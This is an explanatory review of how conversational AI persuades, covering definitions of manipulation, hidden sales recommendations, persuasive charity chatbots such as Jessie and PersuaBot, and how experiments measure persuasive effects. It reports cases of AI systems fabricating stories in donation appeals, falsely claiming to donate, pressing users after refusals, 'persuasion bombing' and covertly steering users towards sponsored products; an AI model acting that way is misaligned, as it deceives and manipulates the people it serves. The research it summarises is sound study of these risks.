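# How Conversational AI Persuades: Dialogue Agents, Measurement and Hidden Sales Recommendations

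## What does it mean for a dialogue system to persuade someone?

A dialogue system is a computer program that people converse with, in writing or aloud. *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) distinguishes task-oriented systems, which do a fixed job such as booking a flight, from chatbots, which imitate loosely structured human conversation. Products such as ChatGPT now do some of both. Even early, primitive chatbots affected their users. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by using simple rules to turn the user's sentences into questions, and people became so involved that they asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while they typed.

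Most chatbots today run on a large language model. Vassar College's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025) explains that such a model is trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. It then writes by picking one likely word after another. The operator steers the chatbot with a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the software adds to every request. Teaching material from UC San Diego says users do not normally know about this text. Two customers of an online shop could open identical chat windows, and neither could tell that the instructions behind one favour a particular brand.

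Researchers call the party who tries to change a mind or a choice the persuader, and the other party the persuadee. In *Persuasion for Good* (2019), Wang, Shi and colleagues gave both roles to people. They asked one participant to persuade another to donate to a charity, and collected 1,017 such conversations. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020), a program acted as the persuader.

A user asks a chatbot which book to buy for a long train journey. The chatbot suggests a novel, they exchange a few messages about it, and the user buys it. Whether the chatbot persuaded the user depends on what the user would have done without the conversation and on what counts as a change.

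### What a conversation can change

A belief is something the user takes to be true, such as that the novel is short. An attitude is a favorable or unfavorable view of something, such as liking the author. An intention is a plan to buy the book, and the action is the purchase. These often change together, but a user can become convinced that the novel is superb and still not buy it.

Studies differ in which of these they record. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) observe that most earlier work looked at opinions on social and political issues and relied on questionnaires. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) went beyond opinions. They asked participants to rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, then to commit to an action in principle and to commit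 money.

Whether a study measures attitudes or choices can affect whether it finds persuasion. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainability with one of four speaking avatars or a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. Straight afterwards, all four avatar groups chose sustainable products more often in an on-screen task than the group without a conversation. Only one avatar, a beluga whale, also produced a detectable improvement in environmental attitudes. Participants didn't pay for anything in the task, so their choices were only a proxy for purchases.

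### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Not every way of getting someone to buy a novel is persuasion. An account that later studies build on comes from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They start from influence in general and divide it into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. The mark of persuasion is that the persuadee can, at least in theory, resist it. It has a rational form and a manipulative form, and deception is a special case of manipulation. Applied to the book recommendation, the terms work out roughly like this:

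| Form of influence | What the influencer does | With the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence | Points out that the novel is short and set in the city where the user is going |
| Manipulation | Exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information | Plays on the user's fear of being the only one who has not read it |
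| Deception (a kind of manipulation) | Instils a false belief | Invents a literary prize |
| Coercion | Uses a threat or an irresistible incentive | Threatens to publish the user's private messages |
| Exploitation | Takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances | Overcharges a user who reads the shop's language poorly |

El-Sayed and colleagues define rational and manipulative persuasion by AI systems in terms of the system's output. In both kinds, the output is likely to lead users to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour. It is rationally persuasive if it does this with facts and reasons, and manipulative if it exploits biases or misrepresents information in a way likely to damage the quality or independence of the person's decision.

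These definitions leave out intention, which accounts of persuasion between people usually include. Researchers can therefore avoid deciding whether a language model can intend anything, and can study persuasion that nobody asked for. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations in which five models answered everyday questions from Reddit with no instruction to persuade. They found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of the popular human replies to the same posts. The models' figure is so high partly because the list of techniques includes any appeal to logic. A language model also played the users, so the study describes how chatbots write but doesn't show whether their replies would change anyone's mind.

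El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation damages the way a person decides, even if they end up enjoying the novel. Rational persuasion doesn't damage that process, but it can still lead to a harmful outcome. For example, someone may follow sound advice to cook a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

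They concede that the two forms are hard to separate in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about their body. Writers also disagree about the word "persuasion". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines it as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. Measurements of changed minds tend to blur the distinction. Akbulut and colleagues set out to study manipulation but call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy", because fair arguments may have caused some of the change.

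Philosophers have not settled the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which its publisher revised in 2026, describes several rival theories, each with awkward cases:

- Some theorists equate manipulation with hidden influence. But nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, and people commonly call them manipulative.
- Others see it as trickery, which lures the target into a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or some other faulty state of mind. Nagging does not obviously fit here either.
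- A theory of manipulation as pressure handles nagging well but leaves out a quiet lie. Accepting either trickery or pressure covers more cases, at the price of leaving unexplained what the two have in common.

Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence is too broad, because graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview would then count as manipulative.

Philosophers have long debated whether advertising manipulates people. Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp argued that it can when it works by something other than information, while Robert Arrington held that it very seldom does. Even accurate information can be manipulative, because the seller chooses which facts to present. A chatbot's answer can likewise be one-sided even if every statement in it is true.

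### What a conversation adds to a message

A poster shows everyone the same message, while in a conversation the two parties take turns and either can take the initiative. A chatbot recommending a novel can ask what the user last enjoyed, drop a thriller if the user says no to thrillers, and answer a complaint that the novel is too long by mentioning its short chapters. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn list similar advantages over static messages and add that a conversational system can invite users to reflect on how their values fit their behaviour.

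These abilities serve both honest and dishonest persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that a system can adjust a manipulative strategy to the user's replies, and that over a long exchange it can move someone in steps too small to notice. They do not regard adaptation as manipulative in itself. Offering arguments for flying less to someone who wants a smaller carbon footprint is part of reasoning with them, because the arguments bear on that person's own goal. Adaptation becomes dangerous when a system detects that a user is prone to anxiety and plays on fear.

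Answering objections can turn into wearing people down. MIT Sloan describes what researchers call "persuasion bombing", in which a person checks a model's output and the model defends it with escalating rhetoric until the person accepts it.

Conversation also benefits the user, who can ask about the novel's weaknesses or request another book if they doubt the recommendation. Still, the conversational format seems to strengthen influence overall. Simon describes a very large British experiment in which conversations shifted political attitudes more than static messages did.

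### Arguments and cues

The Elaboration Likelihood Model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, is the best-known psychological account of why the same answer might persuade one reader by its content and another by its manner. It describes two routes to a change of attitude. On the central route, a person thinks the arguments through, while on the peripheral route, the person relies on cues that have little to do with the merits of the case, such as how attractive or expert the source seems.

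*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the route depends on a person's motivation and ability to think about the message, which in turn depend on factors such as personal relevance and prior knowledge. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) repeats the theory's prediction that attitudes last longer when people reach them by the central route. A user with an hour to spare might compare the novel's plot, price and reviews with two alternatives, while a tired user already on the platform might buy it because the answer sounded knowledgeable.

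Chatbot prose has several of the persuasive cues described in this literature. *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, gives the example of a mental shortcut in which people assume that anyone who speaks for a long time must have a valid point. People are also more inclined to believe information that is easy to process, according to *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025). Language models write long, smooth answers on almost any subject, even when they are wrong, so length and polish are poor guides to the quality of their advice.

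The central and peripheral routes correspond only loosely to rational persuasion and manipulation. The routes describe how the persuadee processes a message, as *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out, whereas manipulation concerns what the persuader does. A tired user on the peripheral route may therefore be getting honest advice, while a careful user on the central route may be weighing invented reviews.

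Kitchen, Kerr and colleagues (2014), in *The elaboration likelihood model*, questioned the model's validity and its relevance in an age of many online and offline media. The model also predates today's chatbots by decades. It provides useful names for two possible explanations, but a given experiment may not show which one accounts for its results.

Persuasion also depends on what people know about the persuader's motives. A related theory, the Persuasion Knowledge Model, holds that people may resist or reinterpret a message once they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* gives the example of social media followers, who may start to question an influencer's recommendation if they know the influencer was paid for it, but may otherwise go by the influencer's looks or popularity.

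### Three recommendations of the same book

The chatbot could recommend the novel in the same words under three arrangements. In the first, nobody has paid for the recommendation, and the chatbot names the novel because it seems to fit the request. In the second, the publisher has paid for promotion, and the title is labeled as sponsored. In the third, the publisher has paid but the user isn't told, which makes it a hidden sales recommendation.

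Salvi and colleagues built an experiment around a choice of this kind. Participants picked a book from a catalogue of Kindle titles, a fifth of which the researchers had randomly designated as sponsored. The researchers warned some participants in advance and showed them a "Sponsored" label. Others saw no label, and the model was instructed to steer them towards the sponsored titles. For a further group, the researchers also told the model to hide the steering. Persuasion is overt when its aim is apparent to the user and covert when it is not, but concealment comes in degrees. An unlabelled sales pitch can fall in between if the model is openly enthusiastic about the book but doesn't disclose the sponsorship.

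It is easier to conceal a sales recommendation in a chat than on a page of search results. Paid search results are separate items that users can scroll past or block, although many people still struggle to recognise them. In a chat, as Salvi and colleagues note, the same model answers the question, selects the products and writes their descriptions.

Whether the hidden recommendation is manipulative depends partly on the theory. Nearly everyone would call it manipulative if the chatbot invented a prize for the novel. Suppose instead that every statement about the novel is true. Someone who equates manipulation with hidden influence can still object, because the payment shaped the advice in a way the user could not see. On the trickery view, it matters whether the chatbot led the user to think the advice was impartial. Under the definition of El-Sayed and colleagues, much depends on whether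 silence about a payment misrepresents information.

In the example, whether the recommendation changed the user's choice is a separate question from whether someone concealed a commercial motive. To answer the first, researchers run controlled experiments that compare what similar users buy with and without the promotion. The second depends on what the chatbot said and the deal behind it, and one way to study it is to search chatbot answers for disguised advertising.

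Whether a recommendation is a hidden sales pitch and whether it changes what someone buys are separate questions. A user who had already decided on the novel may receive a hidden sales pitch and buy what they would have bought anyway. Another user reads the "Sponsored" label, likes the sound of the plot and switches from a different title, so an openly labelled advert has changed the purchase. The unpaid recommendation has no commercial motive, yet it might sway more people than either.

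## How have researchers built dialogue agents that persuade?

Much of the research on persuasive dialogue agents builds on PersuasionForGood, a 2019 collection by Wang and colleagues of 1,017 conversations appealing for donations to one charity, with a record of who then donated. The agents that researchers built from it before 2025 are now outdated, because their language models were far weaker than those in today's chatbots. Their designs are still worth understanding because they differ in how much of the conversation the designer controls.

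### The charity conversations

Wang and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned one person in each pair to be the persuader and the other the persuadee. Any donation came out of the participants' payment for the task and went to Save the Children. Persuaders received tips on strategy with sample sentences, while persuadees knew only that they would be talking about a charity. After at least ten turns, both privately entered the amount they wanted to give, and 545 persuadees, or 54%, gave something. In the conversations that the researchers studied closely, 236 persuadees agreed to donate, but 88 of them gave nothing.

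Four research assistants developed labels for ten persuasion strategies and applied them, sentence by sentence, to 300 of the conversations. Seven of the strategies are appeals, which try to change the persuadee's mind, and three are inquiries, which help the persuader build rapport and tailor later appeals.

| Strategy | What the persuader does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Gives reasons and evidence | A donation could help many young children |
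| Emotional appeal | Stirs empathy, anger or guilt | Children in Syria live with violence every day |
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's record | The charity has high ratings |
| Foot-in-the-door | Asks for a little, then for more | Even a dollar a day can feed a child |
| Self-modelling | Sets an example | "I will match your donation." |
| Personal story | Tells of someone's experience | Two brothers swapped birthday gifts for donations |
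| Donation information | Explains how to give | The money comes out of the task payment |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks if the persuadee knows the charity | "Have you heard of Save the Children?" |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks for the persuadee's opinion | "What do you think of the charity?" |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the persuadee's own life | "Do you have kids?" |

Wang and colleagues also trained a neural network to assign these labels. Its inputs were the words of the sentence, the persuadee's previous message, the sentence's position in the conversation and its emotional tone. It labeled 74.8% of sentences correctly. A program that always answered "none" would have been right about 40% of the time, because that share of the sentences contained no strategy. The network scored 59.6% on macro F1, a stricter measure that gives rare strategies the same weight as common ones.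 Macro F1 combines precision (the share of sentences given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of sentences deserving the label that receive it), then averages over the labels. The network often mislabeled personal stories as emotional appeals.

More elaborate networks did little better. In *Persuasive Dialogue Understanding*, Chen, Ghosal and colleagues (2020) added a component that learns which strategy tends to follow which, and tried replacing an older network design with a Transformer, the type that underlies large language models. Neither change helped, and macro F1 for the persuader's sentences stayed at about 65%. They suspected that the order of persuaders' strategies follows no grammar-like rules, and that 300 conversations were too few for the Transformer to learn from. These results apply to recognising the strategy in a sentence, not to the separate problem of predicting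 who will donate.

### Which strategies went with donations

Wang and colleagues looked for links between persuasion strategies and donations among 252 persuadees. Providing donation information was the only strategy with a statistically significant link of its own. Persuadees were also more likely to donate if their questionnaire answers indicated that they were older, more agreeable, more caring or more rational in their decision-making. Emotional appeals were linked to donations among extroverts but not across the whole group. The researchers cautioned against drawing strong conclusions about such combinations of strategy and personality because the sample was small.

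Wang and colleagues point out that people who already mean to give are more likely to ask how to donate, so a persuader's explanation may follow from the decision to give rather than cause it. Roles were assigned at random, but persuaders chose their strategies as they went along, in response to the other person.

A much larger analysis ran into the same difficulty. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, had three language models relabel all 1,017 conversations with a list of 41 strategies. An expert who checked 100 of the main model's labels accepted 84. The broad categories of strategy hardly helped to predict who donated. They reached a pseudo R² of about 0.015, on a scale where 0 means no improvement over ignoring strategy altogether. The figure rose to 0.082 once the analysis included how positive and interested the persuadee sounded. (Other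 researchers have had language models guess the donation from the persuader's messages alone, as *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) describes.)

Appeals to guilt stood out among the strategies. Persuadees donated in 32.7% of the conversations in which the persuader tried to make them feel guilty, against 56.0% of the others. Guilt may put people off, but persuaders may also resort to it when they expect a refusal. The timing fits the second explanation, since only 15.6% donated when guilt first appeared late in the conversation, compared with 45.9% when it appeared early. The early figure was not reliably different from that for conversations without guilt. Offers to match a donation raise the opposite problem, because a persuader may make them only once the other person seems willing to give.

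Petrova and colleagues found that appeals to guilt were still associated with lower giving after they adjusted for the persuadee's mood and interest. However, they measured mood and interest during the conversation, when the persuader's words could already have affected both. To find out whether appeals to guilt reduce giving, researchers would have to randomly assign some persuaders to use them and others to avoid them.

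### An agent that follows an agenda

Jessie, the chatbot in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, made the same charity appeal by following an agenda. Jessie had three parts, and following one sentence through them shows what each did. In a published example, a user who has heard a little about the charity asks, "Do you know much about the organization?"

1. The understanding module reduces the sentence to one of 14 labels, in this case a request for information about the charity. The trained classifier was right only 62% of the time, so the researchers added hand-written rules, which raised accuracy to 84.1%.
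2. The dialogue manager chooses the next move. Its agenda begins with a greeting and some questions, then runs through the appeals in a fixed order, with credibility first and a personal story last. A factual question interrupts the agenda. The manager therefore schedules an answer, followed by the next item on the agenda, a question about past giving.
3. The generator puts both moves into words. Jessie's reply describes the charity's work for children's rights and then asks, "Have you donated to a charity before?"

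Jessie used fixed templates for its questions. For its appeals, it searched PersuasionForGood for replies human persuaders had given to similar messages, and picked one of the three closest matches at random. This kind of retrieval makes the wording more varied, but it also makes the program repeat people's claims as its own. In the same example, the user mentions having two children, and Jessie's next message includes a remark about "raising my kids in Syria".

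Once a user agreed to donate, Jessie followed the agenda by asking how much, suggesting a larger amount and then confirming the figure. If the user kept refusing, Jessie worked through the remaining appeals and ended the chat. An engineer could see all of these steps in a diagram before anyone used the program. But the fixed agenda also made Jessie rigid. One participant guessed that Jessie was a bot because it would not accept their answer and kept asking.

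The researchers tested Jessie on 790 people, each of whom received $2 and could give any part of it away. They randomly varied the name on the screen, which was either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)", and whether Jessie began with personal questions, non-personal questions, both or neither. Overall, 45% of participants donated, compared with 54% in the human conversations, though the two studies had different participants. Donations did not differ significantly between the four openings.

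The label barely changed whether people believed Jessie was human. Of those who saw "Jessie (bot)", 36.1% thought they had been talking to a human, compared with 34.3% of those who saw only "Jessie". The odds of a donation were about 55% higher among participants who believed Jessie was human, and personal questions seemed to help only with this group.

The researchers randomised the label people saw, not what they believed, so this result doesn't prove that people give less to a machine. A smooth, warm conversation might have made someone more likely both to think Jessie was human and to donate. Among people who believed the label they saw, the researchers found that the odds of donating were about 40% lower under the bot label. But this analysis loses the protection of random assignment, because it compares the third of the "Jessie" group who found the program convincingly human with the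 nearly two thirds of the "Jessie (bot)" group who did not. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether telling people they are talking to a bot reduces donations.

### Adding facts and social replies

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue*, tried to make the agent more responsive without abandoning the agenda. Their system split each reply into a part that responds to the user and a part that makes a persuasive appeal. A dispatcher first classified the user's message. If it was a factual question, the system looked for the most similar question in PersuasionForGood and returned the answer a person had given. If it was a comment, BlenderBot 2.0, a general-purpose chatbot, wrote a social reply. A language model called BART then generated new wording for the next appeal on the agenda.

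Because BART composed its sentences freely, it often used the wrong strategy. The researchers dealt with this by changing the quantity that training tries to minimise, called the loss:

L = L₀ + α · [strategy used ≠ strategy requested]

Here L₀ is the ordinary penalty for predicting the wrong words. The bracket equals 1 when a separate classifier detects the wrong strategy and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the penalty for a mismatch. BART produced the requested strategy no more than 30% of the time without the extra term and 62% of the time with it. Jessie's templates and copied sentences had avoided this problem, so BART's more natural wording made the strategy harder to control.

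In the evaluation, 108 students from a language processing course were randomly assigned to talk to either the full system or BART alone. On a five-point scale, they rated the full system as more competent (3.00 against 2.53) and more confident (3.72 against 3.35), and they wrote longer messages to it. The differences in persuasiveness (2.72 against 2.63) and in the students' stated intention to donate were well within the range of chance. When one student brought up the war in Ukraine, BlenderBot could not produce a reply that passed its own safety check. BART's training conversations never mentioned Ukraine, and it wrote about conflicts in other countries instead.

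### Agents that look ahead

An agent that follows a fixed agenda does not adjust to how well the conversation is going. Sanders, Strzalkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Progression-Aware Autonomous Dialogue Agent*, trained a model to estimate how well it is going at every turn. They first gave each PersuasionForGood conversation a success score, which was the donation plus other features, such as the tone of the messages and the participants' personality scores, each weighted by how strongly it correlated with donations. The model learned to predict this score from the text so far. To choose a reply, the agent drafted three candidates, simulated three five-message continuations of each, and sent the candidate whose continuations had the best average score.

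In the test, a program took over 133 real conversations after their tenth message and wrote both sides to the end. The simulated persuadee pledged money in 38% of conversations without planning and 47% with it. Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that people may not respond as the program did. The problem with the donation data also affects their planner, because it steers towards conversations that resemble successful ones, and the resemblance may have little to do with what made people give.

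Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Reasoning Using Predicted Latent Personality Dimensions for Optimizing Persuasion Outcome*, addressed the causal question more directly, by asking how a user would have reacted had the persuader said something else. One model estimates the user's scores on five standard personality traits from a single exchange. Another learns how users respond, according to the equation

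sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, Lₜ, εₜ₊₁)

in which s is the user's message, a is what the persuader said, L is the estimated personality and ε stands for everything unobserved. The researchers replaced the persuader's real messages with others from the collection and let the model fill in the user's reactions, which gave them 100 alternative versions of the data. They then used reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to pick the persuader's message that promised the largest final donation at each step.

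A separate model, which the researchers had trained on past donations, predicted donations of $506.82 with this method, compared with $477.62 for the original conversations and $453.02 for a version without the personality estimates. The system represents each message, including the imagined reactions, as a list of 768 numbers rather than as text. Zeng and colleagues left it to future work to test whether the resulting dialogues would contain a donation if put into words.

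### Agents built on large language models

All these agents needed specially trained parts, many of which an engineer can replace with written instructions to a large language model. The planner in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (2023), for example, explores possible continuations before it replies, like the agent of Sanders and colleagues. But it generates them by prompting ChatGPT to play the persuadee, who can react in one of five ways, ranging from refusal to donation. To judge how promising a point in the conversation is, the planner appends a question about donating and has the model answer it ten times to estimate how inclined the user is to give, instead of using a score learned from real donations.

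Language models also brought a new problem. When Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*, had GPT-3.5 ask for donations, it made up a poor girl called Maria whom Save the Children had sent back to school. An ordinary fact-checking system would delete Maria and leave a weaker appeal. Their chatbot, PersuaBot, works differently:

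1. The language model drafts a reply without restrictions.
2. The model divides the draft into parts and names the purpose of each, such as telling a story that shows the charity's impact.
3. The system checks the factual claims in each part against text from the charity's website.
4. If a claim fails, the system searches the website for true material that serves the same purpose. In place of Maria it found Maha and Maya, two sisters whom a landmine had injured in Yemen.
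5. The model rewrites the whole reply around the facts it now has, along with answers to any questions the user asked.

Furumai and colleagues had 160 online workers talk to one of four chatbots and rate it. The figures for three of them show the change from the earlier designs:

| Chatbot | Persuasiveness (1 to 5) | Honesty about being a chatbot (1 to 5) | Claims supported by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
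| PersuaBot | 3.9 | 3.8 | 94.3% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 3.5 | 3.8 | 76.1% |
| The 2022 system of Chen and colleagues | 3.3 | 3.2 | 79.9% |

One participant objected that the 2022 system had claimed to donate regularly, using a self-modelling strategy it had learned from people. The evidence for improved accuracy is stronger than the evidence for persuasiveness. The workers were playing a role and rated how persuasive the chatbot seemed, so we can't tell from the study who would have donated. In simulated charity conversations with stubborn users, GPT-3.5 alone scored slightly higher for persuasiveness than PersuaBot (3.9 to 3.6).

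PersuaBot did not need to be trained on charity conversations, and the same design could also recommend trips to Japan or give health advice. But its designers could not know in advance what it would try. They counted 72 strategies in its simulated charity conversations, none of which they had specified. When one simulated user preferred to keep the money, PersuaBot brought up the tax advantages of giving through a retirement account. The fact-check covers claims but not opinions. It also did not stop the chatbots from asking again after a refusal, and Furumai and colleagues suggest that future versions should learn to accept one and end the conversation politely.

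Several designs from 2026 restore some of that control. The simplest method is to give the model a list of strategies to choose from. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) compares versions of a GPT-4o agent. With only a description of the task, the agent persuaded 55.3% of simulated persuadees. With the strategy labels from PersuasionForGood added to its instructions, it persuaded 76.0%. A version that also explained each label persuaded slightly fewer, 70.7%. The 2019 labels are therefore still useful for instructing a model, at least when another program plays the persuadee.

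In *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) took the choice of strategy away from the language model. They studied a fire-rescue scenario in which an operator must persuade a resident to evacuate. A separate component, trained to maximise the chance of evacuation, reads the resident's latest messages and selects a strategy for each turn. This agent persuaded more residents to leave than either a language model without special preparation or one that used generic retrieval. The result held both in simulation and with human participants, whereas few of the earlier planning systems had been tested with people. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train the language models themselves to persuade.

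The political debating system in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) comes closest to the old agenda. At each point, its rules determine which moves are allowed, such as making a claim, contradicting one, asking a question or taking a statement back. Each type of move has its own instructed language model, which drafts three candidate sentences for each of the opponent's sentences it answers. The instructions include what both speakers have committed to so far. As with Jessie in 2020, an engineer can see in advance which kinds of move are possible, but not the exact sentences, because the model writes them afresh each time.

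## How do experiments measure the effect of a conversation?

Experiments measure the effect of a conversation by randomly choosing who talks to the persuasive chatbot and then comparing the groups. Researchers need this comparison because they cannot observe the same person both with and without the conversation. Designers of the charity agents often relied on ratings or simulated users, which don't show what a person would have believed or given without the conversation.

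### The standard design

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a typical version of the design in three experiments with 76,977 British adults:

1. Participants pass a short writing test, answer questions about themselves and rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100.
2. Software randomly assigns them to a persuasive chatbot or a control group. It also picks the language model and its instructions at random.
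3. Those in the persuasion group exchange between two and ten rounds of messages with the chatbot. The average was seven rounds and nine minutes.
4. Everyone rates the same position again straight away. At the end the researchers explain the study.
5. In one of the experiments, the researchers contacted people again a month later and repeated the questions.

The persuasive effect is the difference between the average second ratings of the two groups:

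effect = (average second rating, persuasion group) − (average second rating, control group)

Suppose that average agreement rises from 48 to 60 after a persuasive conversation, and from 48 to 50 after a control conversation. The effect is 60 − 50 = 10 points, not the full 12-point rise in the persuasion group. People's answers drift when they see a question twice, perhaps because they have thought about it more or answered carelessly the first time. The experiment assigned people to groups at random, so the best guess is that the persuasion group would have drifted by the same two points without the persuasion.

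Without a control group, an experiment can't separate the effect of a conversation from changes in people's answers that would have happened anyway. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) asked 200 people five yes-or-no policy questions in Hebrew. Participants then either discussed the questions on Telegram or read a paragraph about each, with a person or a bot as the source, and answered again. In each of the four groups, between 18.4% and 23.6% of the answers changed. The researchers called these changes significant because the confidence intervals excluded zero. But the share of changed answers can't be negative, so a few undecided participants would make it positive even if nobody had argued with them. Answers changed more often when participants had initially disagreed with the source, especially in live discussions, which suggests some real influence. The size of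 that influence can't be determined because no group answered twice without encountering someone else's opinion.

### Why researchers adjust for the first rating

Random groups rarely start out exactly equal. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effect with a regression that takes the first rating into account:

second rating = a + b × (first rating) + τ × T + error

T is 1 for people in the persuasion group and 0 for people in the control group, and τ is the estimated effect. In the example, both groups started at 48, so the adjustment changes nothing and τ is 10. If the persuasion group had by chance started at 51, part of its final lead would come from starting 3 points higher. With b = 0.8, the regression would subtract 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points from that lead.

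The adjustment also makes the estimate more precise. Second ratings vary mostly because people already held different opinions. A firm opponent of a policy will usually still rate it lower than a firm supporter does, whatever the chatbot wrote. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely they vary, of 25 points, and first and second ratings correlate at 0.8. The first rating then explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance, and the remaining variation has an SD of 25 × √0.36 = 15 points. With 500 people in each group, the adjustment shrinks the margin of error around the effect from about 3.1 points to 1.9. The researchers would need nearly three times as many people to get the same precision without it.

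Real studies often need a few more terms. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with human persuaders, many of whom held several conversations, and most participants also took part more than once. Their regression for attitudes was:

post ~ pre + issue + group + attempt + (1 | persuader) + (1 | persuadee)

The symbol ~ means "predicted from". The term "group" corresponds to T, with the control conversation as the baseline, and "attempt" counts the participant's earlier conversations. The last two terms allow for some persuaders being better than others and some participants giving higher ratings in general. Without them, the regression would count twenty conversations by one debater as if they came from twenty different debaters, and the results would look more certain than they are.

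### The same shift on other scales

The same shift in the average can mean that many people changed sides or only a few, depending on where they started. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the control group always ends with an average of 50 and the persuasion group with 60. Anyone above 50 counts as agreeing.

| Spread of opinion | Shift in points | Share who agree | Shift in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
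| Bell curve, SD 25 | 10 | 50% → 66% | 0.40 |
| Bell curve, SD 15 | 10 | 50% → 75% | 0.67 |
| Two camps, at 20 and 80 | 10 | 50% → 50% | 0.33 |

In the last row, everyone shifts by ten points, which moves the camps to 30 and 90, but nobody changes sides. When many people start just below the midpoint, the same shift makes many of them supporters.

The last column divides the shift by the SD so that studies with different scales can be compared. This also makes the same shift look larger when people already agree with one another. The result depends on which SD is used. In the first row, dividing by the full SD of 25 points gives 0.40, while dividing by the 15 points left after adjusting for the first rating gives 0.67.

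Researchers also choose how to turn a graded scale into a yes-or-no measure. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, asked for agreement on a five-point scale, then counted any support as 1 and both opposition and indifference as 0. This measure records a one-step move from indifference to mild support but not a move from strong opposition to indifference.

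A headline figure also depends on which groups the researchers compare. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), David Rand and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or one that favoured Donald Trump. The share intending to vote for Harris rose by about 2.1 percentage points within the group that talked to the pro-Harris chatbot. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups gives a larger figure, about 3.1 points, because the pro-Trump chatbot also moved people towards Trump.

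The measured effect also depends on whose opinions are included. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average persuasive effect was 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 among those who initially disagreed with the position, whose views could shift further toward it. A study that recruits only opponents of a policy will therefore tend to report a larger effect from the same chatbot.

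Even small differences between samples can change an estimated effect. A technical fault in the experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le replaced a campaign video against raising the minimum wage with a blank page. The researchers had to use a result from an earlier study, in which a similar video had shifted opinion by 9.7 percentage points. The two samples differed only slightly in their background characteristics, but the estimate fell to 5.9 points when the researchers gave more weight to the earlier participants who resembled the new ones. Using the published figure would have made the video look much stronger compared with their chatbots.

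### Choosing what to compare with

The control group determines what an effect means. Each of the usual choices removes some explanations for a difference and leaves others.

| Comparison | What the difference measures | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | Everything the persuasive chat did | The arguments, and the experience of using a chatbot |
| Chat on an unrelated topic | What talking about the issue with a persuader did | The arguments, and simply thinking about the issue |
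| Static message | What a conversation adds to a text | Interaction, length and time |
| Human persuader | The chatbot's lead over that person | Speed, length, knowledge and style |

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign videos and gave their control participants an unrelated video or a blank page. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 studies, control participants chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political subject. Both groups therefore spent several minutes typing to a machine, but the neutral chat didn't make control participants think about the policy, and thinking about it could change some minds by itself. A conversation about the same policy with an even-handed chatbot would come closer to isolating the effect of the one-sided arguments.

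Researchers can measure what conversation adds by comparing it with a static message. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further than a 200-word message by the same model. They compared the two persuasive groups directly, without using the control group. Part of the difference may come from the chance to ask questions and object, and part from the amount of material that fits into a nine-minute exchange.

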